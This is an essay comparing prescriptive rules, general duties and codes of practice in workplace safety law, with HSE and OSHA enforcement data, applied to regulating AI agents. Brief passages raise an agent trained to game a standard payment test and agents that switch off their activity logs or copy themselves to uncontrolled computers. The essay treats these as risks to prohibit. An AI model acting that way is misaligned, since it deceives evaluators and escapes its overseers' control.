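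The American aviation regulator chose the first wording in 1959. Diver shows that each way of writing an exception for healthy pilots brings back an old problem. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A test that required pilots to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but would measure the wrong thing. An accurate medical exception would need the tables. Officials would also have to process applications for exceptions, which would use up part of the money that the simple rule saved.

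Examiners can also misread a vague standard and ground the wrong pilots. Diver argues that precise wording replaces errors in applying the law with errors in writing it. He suggests that a lawmaker could measure both by asking a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that agree with each other would indicate the rule's transparency, the share that match the lawmaker's intention would indicate its congruence, and the time people took would indicate its accessibility. He considers such tests expensive and imperfect, but a regulator could run one on a draft rule for AI agents before thousands of firms had to obey it.

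Over-inclusion matters most when it stops something valuable. Diver notes that American courts are especially wary of broad restrictions on speech and of rigid death penalty laws, because mistakes there do so much harm. By the same reasoning, a crude rule is easier to defend when the conduct it wrongly stops has little value. The £200 limit would delay some harmless hotel bookings while a member of staff pressed a button, but that is a minor inconvenience if the button prevents many unauthorised payments.

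### Loopholes and box-ticking

Rules also leave gaps. Nobody had written a rule against the Citigroup traders' strategy, and a firm that knows the exact limit can design its product around it. The usual example is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running. A developer could similarly train an agent to do well in a standard payment test without improving it anywhere else.

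The usual remedy for gaps in the rules is to add a general duty, as British safety law does. Firms lose some certainty, because obeying the rules is no longer a complete defence. But the rules keep most of their advantage in enforcement, since an inspector can deal with common breaches by checking the rules and use the general duty only for unusual cases.

The objection that prescriptive rules encourage box-ticking is weaker than it sounds. Banks ticked boxes under broad principles too, when they bought elaborate systems to show that they treated customers fairly. Box-ticking can also protect people from some dangers. A guard on a power press protects the operator's hand even if the employer fitted it only because the law requires it. The objection is stronger where safety depends on people continuing to look for new dangers, as it does with an agent that visits new websites every day.

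### Shared interests and weak inspection

Lord Robens's committee believed that employers and workers had a natural common interest in safety. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte have spent years attacking that belief. They identify common interest as the principle that formally underpins the 1974 Act, and find earlier forms of it in nineteenth-century regulation. If the belief is wrong, an employer deciding what is reasonably practicable has a conflict of interest, because it pays for a machine guard while the worker risks losing a hand without one.

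A regulator can correct for this by inspecting often and punishing breaches, but a government can withdraw the inspectors. Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *Deadly Consensus*, describe "regulatory degradation" over 12 years, including the first 11 years of the Labour government elected in 1997. They argue that the academic theories then in favour were easy to degrade because those theories suited a government committed to free markets. A government can weaken a goal-setting system in this way while leaving the statute unchanged, because fewer people check whether firms have met their duty.

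Their *Regulatory Surrender*, published the same year, uses official documents and freedom-of-information requests to dispute the claim that Britain has one of the world's best safety records. In the campaign magazine Hazards, Whyte summed up HSE's alternatives to enforcement as "trust me!" He argued that an agency that believes only a few bad apples break the law will pursue a small minority and leave the rest alone.

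Both men are committed critics, and their evidence is more about inspection than about how lawmakers write duties. A rule about guards also needs somebody to enforce it. The rule does have an advantage when inspectors are scarce, because a worker can photograph a missing guard and send the picture to a union or a newspaper, while a failure to do what was reasonably practicable is much harder to photograph. Yet even Tombs (2017), who wrote in *Dangerous Times* that enforcement capacity "lacks credibility", thought that simple changes to the existing framework could make a radical difference. He was asking for more enforcement, which is possible under a goal-setting law.

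### Starting with principles and writing rules later

The conflict of interest between a firm and the people it endangers also appears in the debate about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They are unsure whether this favours rules, because companies can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly, or principles, because companies will look for loopholes in rules.

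A lawmaker can decide how precise to be for each requirement, instead of choosing one method for the whole law. The decision depends partly on how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it. Without that knowledge, a precise rule is likely to require the wrong thing. A strong need for legal certainty favours precision. A conflict of interest can too, though closer oversight might also deal with it. The lawmaker then decides whether the statute, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. This depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives fit the public aim and whether a higher body can supervise the work.

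Some requirements already pass these tests. Schuett and colleagues think a law could now specify which categories of information developers must report about their models. They favor general requirements for checking training data, because nobody fully understands what dangers a dataset can create.

For most requirements they recommend starting with a binding principle, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and writing more rules as good practice emerges. Oversight would be strict even at this early stage. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices, and independent specialists would test models and audit the companies' claims. Governments would also urgently need to build their own expertise.

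The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Besides the conflict of interest, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that if any of these assumptions is wrong, a system with more rules might be better.

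The assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices is probably the weakest. Finding faults in a safety case is usually easier than writing one, but Britain's financial regulator had access to Northern Rock and still failed to ask the right questions. The last assumption is reasonable for companies worth billions and much less so for a travel company that deploys somebody else's agent. Schuett and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier developers, whose widely used systems they expect to pose the largest and least understood risks, and want lighter regulation where the risks are smaller and better understood.

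The American nuclear industry went through the stages in the opposite order. Its regulator began with specific requirements, but these failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and many considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that the military had developed nuclear technology, so the regulators started with more expertise than the industry. In AI, the companies have most of the expertise. The order therefore seems to depend on who knows more at the start, and a government that built up expertise could begin writing rules sooner.

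Their plan sets no date for moving from principles to rules. A regulator under pressure from industry could postpone the change for years, which is the kind of decay that Tombs and Whyte describe. A legislature could guard against this by requiring the regulator to report every two years on which principles are ready to become rules, and to explain each decision to leave one as a principle.

The EU has partly taken the same approach. Its AI Act, which passed shortly before Schuett and colleagues published their proposal, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025 a voluntary code of practice added detail and gave those developers a way to show that they comply.

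### Fixed prohibitions on AI conduct

A legislator might want to ban a few things immediately, even while most of the law remains general. Schuett and colleagues say a law could, for example, specify which training procedures developers may use, name capabilities that no model may have, or cap the computing power used in training. They cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, for the cap.

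Diver's three qualities help to compare a cap on computing power with a ban on dangerous capabilities. A cap is transparent, and a developer knows before training starts whether it will exceed it. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to the danger. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, which is less drastic than banning models above that threshold. A ban on a dangerous capability targets the harm more directly, but capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so a developer might break the law before realizing it.

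A ban on particular conduct by an agent avoids some of these problems, because the developer and deployer can build in the limit and check for breaches. For example, the law might forbid running an agent that can switch off its own activity log or copy itself to computers its operator does not control. The AI Act already prohibits certain practices, though these concern what people do with AI more than how an agent behaves during a task.

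The case for such bans is strongest where a single breach could cause severe or irreversible harm and the forbidden act has little legitimate use, so that an overly broad ban prevents little of value. A "reasonably practicable" test requires firms to estimate probabilities, which they can rarely do well for a new agent. A ban removes that need. It also does not let a manager facing a deadline decide that a particular risk is worth taking. Governments sometimes ban a material outright for workplace safety, as Australia did with engineered stone, whose dust had given stoneworkers an incurable lung disease.

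Such rules are harder to draft than these examples suggest. It is unclear whether an agent that deletes last year's log to free disk space has "switched off" its log, and a rule against copying agents between computers might cover a company's nightly backups. Judges faced the same sort of question when they had to decide which colliery machinery was dangerous enough to be "securely fenced". A drafter could avoid some of this difficulty by defining the breach as something an inspector can observe, such as any period in which an agent acted and left no record.

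## What legal force a code of practice can have

A code of practice gets its legal force from the statute behind it, and legislatures have used the name for documents with very different legal effects. In Great Britain, a defendant that broke an approved code has to prove it met its legal duty in another way. Under the model law that most of Australia shares, a code is evidence that a court may use as it sees fit. Queensland and New South Wales require firms to follow the code or do at least as well. If a firm follows Victoria's codes, the law protects it from liability, and New Zealand has passed a law to do the same.

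### A warehouse without a walkway

Suppose an approved code says that a warehouse should separate people on foot from forklift trucks with a walkway behind a barrier. Instead of building one, a firm fits its trucks with sensors that slow them to a very low speed when somebody comes near, because a barrier would cost £30,000 and take up a row of racking. A truck hits a worker in a shared aisle and breaks her ankle, and the regulator prosecutes the firm for failing to keep her safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

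Everyone agrees that the walkway is missing, but they disagree about whether the sensors protected workers as well as a barrier would have. There is little evidence because few warehouses have used such sensors. Suppose that after hearing the experts, the court thinks it 40 per cent likely that the sensors were as good. Real courts don't put numbers on their doubts, but the figure helps to show how much depends on which side has to prove its case on this point.

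### Britain: the firm must prove that it met the duty another way

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow an approved code does not by itself make anyone liable in a civil or criminal case. But the failure can help prove a criminal charge when a firm is prosecuted for breaking a legal requirement that had an approved code at the time. If the prosecution proves that the firm did not follow a relevant provision of the code, the court must treat the point that the provision bears on as proved, unless the firm shows that it met the requirement in some other way.

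Section 40 requires an employer to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its guide to enforcement, explains that this is a legal burden, not an evidential one. The employer must therefore persuade the court that its case is more likely true than not. A defendant with an evidential burden, such as someone who pleads self-defence, only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

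In the warehouse case, the prosecution proves that the firm employed the injured worker, that the trucks put her at risk and that the firm had not built the walkway. The firm must then prove that it did enough. If the court thinks it only 40 per cent likely that the sensors were as good as a barrier, that defence fails. The firm can still argue that the cost of a barrier was grossly disproportionate to the risk, but that argument looks weak when the barrier costs £30,000 and a truck could crush somebody.

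The two sections overlap, but section 40 applies even without a code and only to duties limited by what is practicable, while section 17 requires a code but also covers stricter duties. For example, British regulations of 1992 require employers to organise every workplace so that pedestrians and vehicles can circulate safely, and that duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable. A prosecutor relying on it could not use section 40, but could use section 17 to make the missing walkway count against the firm.

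Where both sections apply, the code's main effect is probably to narrow the argument. The court starts from the missing barrier and the firm has to explain it, whereas without a code the firm could say that nobody had ever suggested a barrier, and the two sides might argue about every precaution a warehouse could take. HSE still advises the prosecution to bring evidence of what the firm could reasonably have done, because it may lose the chance once it has closed its case. The court may also consider how far the firm fell short when it decides the sentence.

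Making a defendant prove its innocence needs a justification. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Davies* (2002) that section 40 was justified, necessary and proportionate, but in 2007 it reduced a similar burden in the Official Secrets Act to an evidential one, to protect the right to a fair trial. The practical argument for section 40 is that the firm has the maintenance records, the quotation for the barrier and the results of any tests, while the prosecutor has to get them from the firm. This argument is stronger for an AI agent, because the developer and the deployer may have the only logs of what it did. But the burden also means that the warehouse firm can be convicted of a crime even if the court sees a 40 per cent chance that its sensors were as safe as the barrier.

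The British design suits a large firm with safety engineers, who can test a new method before using it and keep the results. A small firm with the same good idea but no test data would probably do better to build the walkway. The design works badly when a code is out of date. If HSE had written the provision on walkways before such sensors existed, the missing barrier would still count against the firm until it proved its case.

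Section 17 also gives no formal protection to a firm that follows the code. HSE assures employers in its codes that following the advice is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers, but this assurance is not in the section itself.

### The Australian model law: the code as evidence

Australia's governments agreed on a model safety law to give firms the same duties across states, and most of the country adopted it from 2012 onwards. Its rule on codes is milder than Britain's. SafeWork NSW's *Codes of practice* explains that a court may treat a code as evidence of what is known about a hazard and how to control it, and may rely on the code in deciding what was reasonably practicable.

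New Zealand based its rule on the Australian one. Section 226 of the *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* provides that a code creates no enforceable rights or obligations. The defendant may show that it complied in a different way, to a standard equal to or higher than the code's.

The word "may" in these provisions lets a court under the model law give the code as much weight as it thinks right, whereas a British court must treat the point as proved unless the firm answers it. The model law also has no equivalent of section 40, so the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the firm left out a reasonably practicable precaution.

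In the warehouse case, the code is still evidence for the prosecution that people in the trade knew about the danger and regarded a barrier as an ordinary precaution. But the firm doesn't have to prove anything about its sensors. A 40 per cent chance that they were as good as a barrier is a reasonable doubt, so the court should acquit the firm, though a British court would convict it on the same evidence.

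Few disputes need to reach court. An inspector can refer to a code in an improvement notice, which orders a firm to fix a problem by a certain date, or in a prohibition notice, which stops an activity. For a firm that is never taken to court, these notices may be the main way a code has force.

The design favours firms that depart from a code, whether their reasons are good or bad. Even if the warehouse had fitted no sensors, its lawyers could argue that a barrier was not practicable in that building, and the prosecution would have to prove that it was. The criminal law treats most defendants this way, and it protects a firm whose premises don't suit the code. But managers may come to see codes as optional.

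### Queensland and New South Wales: follow the code or do at least as well

Queensland had a stricter rule until the national model law replaced it in 2012. The state's 1995 Act required a firm to follow the code or use another method that protected people at least as well. In October 2016 two workers died at the Eagle Farm racecourse in Brisbane and four visitors died on a water ride at the Dreamworld theme park. The state government commissioned Tim Lyons to lead a best practice review of its safety regulator. In 2017 the review recommended restoring codes to their earlier status. The state's parliament did this by adding section 26A to its Act, and the section took effect on 1 July 2018.

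Queensland was therefore returning to a rule it had used before. New South Wales has had its own section 26A since 1 July 2026, and SafeWork NSW now describes codes as "minimum performance standards". In both states, a firm breaks a legal duty if it neither follows the code nor meets the same standard by other means.

At the warehouse, the prosecution proves that the code called for a walkway and that the firm had none. The firm answers that its sensors gave an equal or higher standard of safety. Who has to prove this is open to argument. If equivalence is part of the duty, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, and a firm with a 40 per cent chance of being right about its sensors is acquitted. If equivalence is an exception to the duty, the firm may have to prove it, and the same firm would then lose. A legislature that copies section 26A should specify whether equivalence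 is part of the duty or an exception to it.

In New South Wales, the firm also has no obvious way to argue that the barrier cost too much, an argument it could make in Britain. Where a code there uses the word "should", a business can choose another method only if the result is at least as safe.

Equivalence can be hard to show even for a good method. Suppose a barrier prevents 99 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise happen. To be 95 per cent confident that the sensors do as well, the firm would need about 300 test encounters without a single failure. A system that failed one time in 100 would get through that many encounters only about 5 per cent of the time, since

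0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Few warehouses would run such a test, but a travel company could run 300 trial payments with an AI agent in an afternoon. A duty to match the code may therefore suit software better than forklifts, provided that the trials resemble real use.

Section 26A also changed the effect of existing codes. Of the nearly 50 codes that SafeWork NSW lists, eleven date from 2019 or earlier, when a code in New South Wales was only evidence. Firms now have to match a standard that a code states with "should", while "may" marks an option. A recommendation written with "should" in 2019 is therefore now in effect a legal requirement. Future drafters might respond by using "may" more often, which would weaken the codes.

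Firms that already follow the codes gain most, since their competitors can no longer save money by ignoring them. Firms with unusual premises do worse, and so does anyone who wants to try something new without much data. Following every code is not a complete defence. SafeWork NSW warns that the codes may not cover every hazard, and firms must still consider all the risks of their work.

### Victoria and New Zealand: protection for firms that follow the code

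A safe harbour addresses a different complaint, from firms that follow the regulator's advice and still can't be sure they have done enough. Victoria, which never adopted the model law, has one. Its Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004 treats an employer that follows an official "compliance code" as having met its duty, to the extent that the code covers that duty. Ignoring the code is not in itself an offence.

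New Zealand's government wanted to give firms the same certainty. *Health and safety reform*, from MBIE, the ministry responsible for safety law, reports that more than 1,000 people took part in a 2024 consultation, and that a major theme was that businesses did not know what they had to do. The explanatory note to the *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* adds that the broad duties had led to confusion and overcompliance. Under the bill, anyone who follows a code on a specific risk counts as having met the duty for that risk, though firms can still comply in another way. The reform also lightens the duties of businesses with fewer than 20 workers.

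A safe harbour is useful only if there is a code to follow. The regulators had developed relatively few codes since the 2015 Act, and most of those in use came from the previous law of 1992. The bill therefore allowed unions, employers' organisations and others to draft codes, which the regulator would review and the minister could approve.

The safe harbour covers new codes and only two existing ones, on forestry and on loading and unloading ships. The other existing codes are excluded because, according to the explanatory note, most of the older codes were not written with this status in mind. New South Wales, by contrast, gave new force to its old codes as well as its new ones.

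Published accounts disagree about when the safe harbour starts. The law firm Simpson Grierson gives 10 July 2026, the day after the amendment received royal assent. WorkSafe New Zealand, the main regulator, gives 1 April 2027, as does *How New Zealand's workplace safety law changed* (Mitchell, 2026).

The July date fits an earlier version of the bill. According to Site Safe's *Summary of the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill Select Committee*, the select committee wanted the clauses on the use of codes in court to start the day after assent and the rest on 1 November 2026. New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, then got the Act's start delayed to April 2027. WorkSafe's date is probably right, because the regulator gives it specifically for the safe harbour and says new codes qualify only if the minister approves them on or after that date.

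The law could change again before then. Ahead of the November 2026 general election, Labour promised to repeal the amendment if it won, and New Zealand First wanted to revisit parts of it whatever the result.

A safe harbour does not protect the warehouse with the sensors, because that firm did not follow the code. The firm is prosecuted under the general duty and the prosecution still bears the burden of proof, so the firm's 40 per cent case is enough for an acquittal.

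Suppose instead that the firm had built the walkway exactly as the code describes. The walkway ends at the loading bay, where delivery drivers climb down from their lorries, and a forklift hits a driver there. The firm would produce evidence that it had followed the code's provisions. The prosecution would reply that those provisions dealt with the aisles and not the loading bay. The court would focus on whether the code covered the bay, and if it did, nobody could ask whether a careful firm would have done more.

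Mitchell reports that while officials were developing the policy, WorkSafe was concerned that a business might follow an approved process while an unsafe situation remained outside the scope of the code. Whether the business would be protected in that case depends on how widely a court reads the protection. The bill tied it to a specific risk, so a firm that followed a code on forklifts would still have to deal with a dangerous roof. It is much harder to say whether a forklift in an aisle and a forklift in a loading bay are the same risk.

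A safe harbour can also stop standards from rising. Suppose somebody invents a cheap device, three years after the minister approves the code, that stops a truck before it can reach a pedestrian. Under a general duty, a firm with a barrier would have to add the device if that was reasonably practicable. Under a safe harbour, it could wait until the minister revised the code. Master Builders, the builders' trade association, foresaw this problem in its *RMBA Submission on Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill*, which supported new codes for construction but asked that they be "not a ceiling" but encourage higher standards where practicable.

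The rules on drafting add to the risk. As in Britain, a trade association could write the first draft, but here the document would determine when the association's own members are safe from prosecution. The committee's version of the bill has some protection against this. The regulator must check that a draft is technically accurate and consistent with the legal duty, though Site Safe notes that the regulator may amend the draft only on those grounds and to fit other laws. The 2015 Act also requires the minister to confirm that unions, employers' organisations and other affected people took part in consultation. These checks should catch a draft that is plainly too weak, but they are less likely to catch one that is merely convenient for the industry.

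Firms gain most from a safe harbour when their work closely resembles the situation in the code. A forestry company with ordinary equipment can follow the forestry code and stop worrying about the risks it covers. A firm with an unusual operation gains little, because the code may not describe what it does.

### Treating followers and departers separately

A code affects firms that depart from it and firms that follow it, and a legislature can decide separately how to treat each group.

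| Law | A firm that departs from the code | A firm that follows the code |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Must prove that it met the duty another way | Usually satisfies HSE but has no formal protection |
| Australian model law | Faces the code as evidence, while the prosecution must prove the breach | Can use the code as evidence in its favour |
| Queensland and New South Wales | Breaks the law unless its own method is at least as good | Must still manage risks that the code leaves out |
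| Victoria, and New Zealand under its amendment | Faces prosecution only under the general duty or regulations | Counts as having met the duty for the risks that the code covers |

A statute could combine Queensland's treatment of firms that depart from a code with Victoria's treatment of firms that follow it. The code would then work almost like a prescriptive rule with an exception for equally good methods. Officials would need to write it as carefully as a regulation, which removes some of the advantage of a code they can revise quickly. Britain's combination leaves firms with more uncertainty but still gives them a reason to look beyond the code.

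For AI agents, the harder choice is how to treat firms that follow the code. A travel company that deploys somebody else's agent would like to know that following the code on payments is enough. Developers can already use the EU's voluntary code for a similar purpose. But the first code for a new technology will probably miss some hazards, and a broad safe harbour would excuse the firms best placed to notice them. A legislature could limit the protection to named risks, such as unauthorised payments, and let it expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it. The travel company would still be responsible if the agent emailed a customer's passport number to the wrong hotel.

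## How well codes have been enforced

Some of the people the Robens committee consulted feared that nobody could enforce a code. HSE wins about nine in ten of the cases it brings, but this is weak evidence against that fear. HSE chooses its cases and most defendants plead guilty, so it would probably have a high conviction rate under almost any kind of law. Inspectors' notices, American cases and studies of inspection are better evidence on whether broad duties are hard to enforce.

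### HSE's figures since 2018

| Year | Prosecutions completed | Conviction rate | Fines | Enforcement notices | Proactive inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 361 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021/22 | 290 | – | – | – | about 16,700 |
| 2022/23 | 216 | 94% | – | – | 16,800 |
| 2023/24 | 248 | about 92% | – | about 7,000 | – |
| 2024/25 | 246 | 96% | over £33m | over 4,400 | over 13,200 |
| 2025/26 | 265 | 88% (July 2026 figure) | over £34m | over 4,800 | 14,997 |

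The figures up to 2022/23 come from the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*, and those for 2023/24 from the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The next row is from HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). Most of the last row comes from HSE's newest annual report, which the lawyer Kevin Bridges summarised in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks* (2026). The 88 per cent is an earlier figure that HSE gave at its annual meeting in July 2026, when it counted 250 prosecutions, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

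HSE completed 40 per cent fewer prosecutions in 2022/23 than in 2018/19, and the number has since risen by about a third of that drop. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, but British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern* reported that HSE was already worried about falling convictions in 2018/19. In a single year, improvement notices fell from about 5,200 to 3,200 and prohibition notices from about 1,800 to 1,200, a combined drop of more than a third.

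Parliament did not change the general duties in these years, and approved codes kept the same legal force. The swings must therefore come mostly from something other than the form of the law, such as the number of inspectors, their experience and the hazards they look for. HSE missed its target of 14,000 inspections in 2024/25 because training and the visits at which inspectors found something wrong both took longer than planned. It had also focused its inspections mainly on ill health, which may produce fewer notices than looking for unguarded machines. It beat the target the following year.

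### What a conviction rate leaves out

An HSE lawyer may start a prosecution only if a court is more likely than not to convict and the case is in the public interest. A case can fail the first test because a witness is unreliable, or because the law is so vague that nobody can predict the verdict. Either way, the case never reaches court, so it doesn't lower the conviction rate.

Conviction rates can hide differences in how often breaches are punished. Suppose inspectors find 1,000 serious breaches of a precise rule and 1,000 of a broad duty. Prosecutors think they have a strong enough case for 300 breaches of the rule and 100 of the duty, and courts convict in 95 per cent of the prosecutions in both groups. The courts have then punished 285 firms for breaking the rule but only 95 for breaching the duty. To see this difference, a researcher would need to know how many of the breaches inspectors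 found were not prosecuted.

Guilty pleas make the rate even less informative. About 95 per cent of HSE's prosecutions end in a guilty plea, according to *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025) by the Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI), which checks the work of public prosecutors. At that rate, at most about 12 of the 246 cases in 2024/25 went to trial. Only those trials could have required a court to decide whether a disputed precaution was reasonably practicable. A guilty plea doesn't prove that the firm found the law clear, because an early plea lowers the fine and a firm that would have to prove its own defence may give up a reasonable argument.

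A firm that pleads guilty counts as convicted, so if 95 per cent of defendants had pleaded guilty again in 2025/26, the conviction rate would have been at least 95 per cent, not 88 per cent. Perhaps more firms contested their cases, HSE dropped more cases after charge, or the two figures count cases differently. The number of failed prosecutions rose from about 10 to about 30, so a few cases with several defendants each could account for much of the change.

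No published series seems to separate prosecutions that relied on an approved code from the rest. Even simpler breakdowns are hard to get. In August 2026 the MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how many notices HSE had issued in 2024/25 for work-at-height breaches that put people other than employees at risk. The minister gave no number and linked to HSE's public register of notices (UK Parliament, *Work at Height Regulations 2005*, 2026).

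Prosecutions also tend to come after somebody has been hurt. HSE describes prosecutions of four companies in its 2024/25 report, and at three of them someone had been killed or seriously injured. At Dodwell Farm, a man repairing a barn fell about 10 metres through the roof, and HSE found no barriers, netting or access equipment. The company was fined £133,000. An accident makes the danger much easier to prove, so these cases are a poor guide to how well HSE could prosecute a firm where nobody had yet been hurt.

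Prosecutions can take years. A worker at Tata Chemicals Europe died after his foot slipped into a trough of caustic liquid in 2016, and the company was fined over £1 million in June 2024. An explosion at a BioDynamic waste plant injured two employees in 2017, and the fine came in November 2024. HSE had stopped work on that plant's digesters early in its investigation, which probably did more to protect the remaining staff than a fine seven years later.

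### What the inspectorate found in HSE's files

Until 2022, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspector who investigated an accident also decided whether to prosecute. HSE then gave that decision to its own lawyers, and later invited HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate to check their work. The inspectorate examined 26 case files. HSE had charged the defendants in 20 of these cases, expecting a guilty plea in each, and had dropped the other six.

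The lawyers correctly applied the national test for prosecutors in 19 of the 20 charged cases and all six dropped ones. Their analysis and strategy fully met HSE's standard in 15 of the 26 files and partly met it in the other 11. These are good results, but the sample is small. Lawyers who applied the test correctly only 80 per cent of the time would still get at least 19 out of 20 cases right about 7 per cent of the time.

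The dropped cases matter more, because any harm from a vague law would show up there. An internal HSE review in November 2024 found that lawyers were inconsistent in deciding to take no further action. HSE now makes them complete a detailed 12-page form, and HMCPSI thinks the work that followed the review directly improved their decisions, but six files are too few to confirm this. The sample also had no case that HSE expected to be contested, so it doesn't show how the lawyers handle a dispute over what was reasonably practicable.

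Most of the weaknesses were practical. Senior managers blamed poor files on high turnover among inspectors, a shortage of staff to assemble the evidence and inspectors' lack of practice. The lawyers sent back five of the 26 files for more work, four of them after more than ten weeks. Many of the lawyers had come from the Crown Prosecution Service with little experience of safety law, and their online resource page had no direct links to HSE's key guidance. HSE's practice on listing unused evidence did not follow current law, partly because inspectors rarely faced a defendant who pleaded not guilty.

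All of this would also hamper a prosecution under a precise rule, but an inspectorate with inexperienced investigators will find it hardest to prosecute under whichever kind of law needs the most evidence.

### Proving that a firm should have done more

In *Evidential stage*, part of a guide it has since archived, HSE told the officials who approved prosecutions that it may take more evidence to prove a breach of a broad duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" than a breach of an absolute duty.

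If a regulation requires a fixed guard on every press, the prosecutor needs a photograph of the press without its guard and proof of who was responsible for it. Under the general duties, the prosecutor must also consider whether there was a material risk, meaning one that was neither trivial nor fanciful, and whether some danger was foreseeable, though the accident itself need not have been. Even though the employer bears the burden of proof, a careful prosecutor will prepare evidence on the available precautions, what they cost and what similar firms do.

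An approved code can supply much of this evidence, so HSE's advice is a stronger argument against broad duties without a code than against codes.

### Notices and the hazards inspectors can measure

HSE issued about 18 notices for every prosecution it completed in 2024/25. Under the 1974 Act, inspectors can issue an improvement notice if they believe a firm is breaking the law. To issue a prohibition notice, they need only believe that an activity risks serious injury. Neither notice requires a court's approval, though the firm can appeal to an employment tribunal.

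A notice turns a broad duty into an instruction to one firm, with a deadline. Failing to comply by the deadline is an offence, so the prosecutor can rely on that failure and does not have to argue again about what was reasonably practicable. This removes much of the extra work that a broad duty creates.

After several inspections, HSE issued seven improvement notices to Warmsworth Stone, which carves limestone, granite and marble, for problems including stone dust, bacteria in the water supply and poor welfare facilities. Inspectors returned in August 2023 and gave the company more time, but by their September visit it had still not complied with five of the notices. HSE prosecuted without waiting for a worker to become ill, and the company and its director were fined just under £20,000 in total. The duty was therefore enforceable, but fines of this size may not deter a company that saves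 money by postponing work on its dust controls.

Regulators can also issue notices to firms that nobody had thought of as a source of danger. In July 2026 HSE issued its first prohibition notice to an occupational health provider, which employers pay to check their workers for early signs of disease. Bridges reports that the provider's staff were unqualified, inadequately trained and unsupervised. HSE said this put workers at risk of "serious and irreversible harm". HSE could act under existing law, without waiting for a rule about such providers.

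Duties seem easier to enforce when inspectors can see or measure whether they have been met. Noise is one of the easier hazards because the regulations set exposure levels in decibels. HSE made more than 1,700 assessments of noise controls in 2024/25 and issued over 100 improvement notices. Inspectors can also check asbestos duties, which require whoever is responsible for a building to find out whether it contains asbestos, keep a record and plan how to manage it. After visits to 303 schools and 286 local authority premises, HSE served improvement notices on around one in ten duty holders.

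Enforcement is much harder for work-related stress. HSE says there is little evidence that employers take effective measures against it, and HSE's latest figure for the number of people affected is 1 million, up for the second year running. Its standards for managing stress are guidance and have never been an approved code. According to *Work-related stress* (2026), by the campaign group Scottish Hazards, HSE apparently cannot readily establish how often it has taken action against employers over stress, more than 20 years after it introduced the standards. An approved code would give inspectors something firmer to cite. But they would still have no way to measure stress as a decibel meter measures noise, and research for HSE suggests that HSE's present guidance is too complex and does not fit modern workplaces.

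A comparison with New Zealand also suggests that a code's legal force has little effect on the number of notices. Courts there have so far treated codes only as evidence, and most of the codes are old. The regulator still issued 4,595 improvement notices and 1,081 prohibition notices in 2025/26, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026), more than HSE issued in a country with about thirteen times as many people.

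Much of the gap between New Zealand and Britain is in the number of visits. New Zealand's inspectors carried out 12,880 workplace assessments, almost as many as HSE's 14,997 inspections. They issued about 44 notices for every 100 visits and HSE about 32, although some notices follow accident investigations and some firms get several. The comparison is rough because HSE's figures leave out local authorities' inspections, which cover many shops, offices and warehouses, and because New Zealand workplaces may be more dangerous. But if enforcement depended on strong codes, Britain should not be so far behind.

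### American citations with and without a specific standard

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces both detailed standards and a broad duty. Congress required employers to follow the standards and, under the "general duty clause", to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA handles complaints, inspections and citations (formal accusations that usually carry a penalty) in the same way for both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*.

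OSHA's standards and the general duty clause differ in what the agency must prove when an employer contests a citation. Under a standard, OSHA must show that the standard applied, that the employer did not follow it, that workers had access to the danger and that the employer knew of the violation or should have known. OSHA's experts have usually decided that the hazard is serious, and what to do about it, before they issue the standard. Under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove those points in every case, by showing that there was a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously harm someone and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

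A.H. Sturgill, a roofing company, contested a citation OSHA issued after a worker died in hot weather. OSHA had no specific standard on heat and relied on the general duty clause. In 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears such disputes, rejected the citation. EHS Daily Advisor's *Citations Vacated as Safety Board Says General Duty Clause Used as ‘Gotcha’* reported that two of its members complained that OSHA used the clause as a "gotcha" or "catchall" for hazards without a standard. They thought this left employers confused about what they had to do.

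OSHA could still use the clause after the decision. Some experts said that the decision depended on very specific facts, and the commission (OSHRC) upheld another general duty citation within days, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners*. But OSHA can put a lot of work into a case and still lose. In a later case against Williams Brothers, a commission judge threw out a single general duty citation, with a proposed penalty of only $14,502, after a two-day hearing in 2023.

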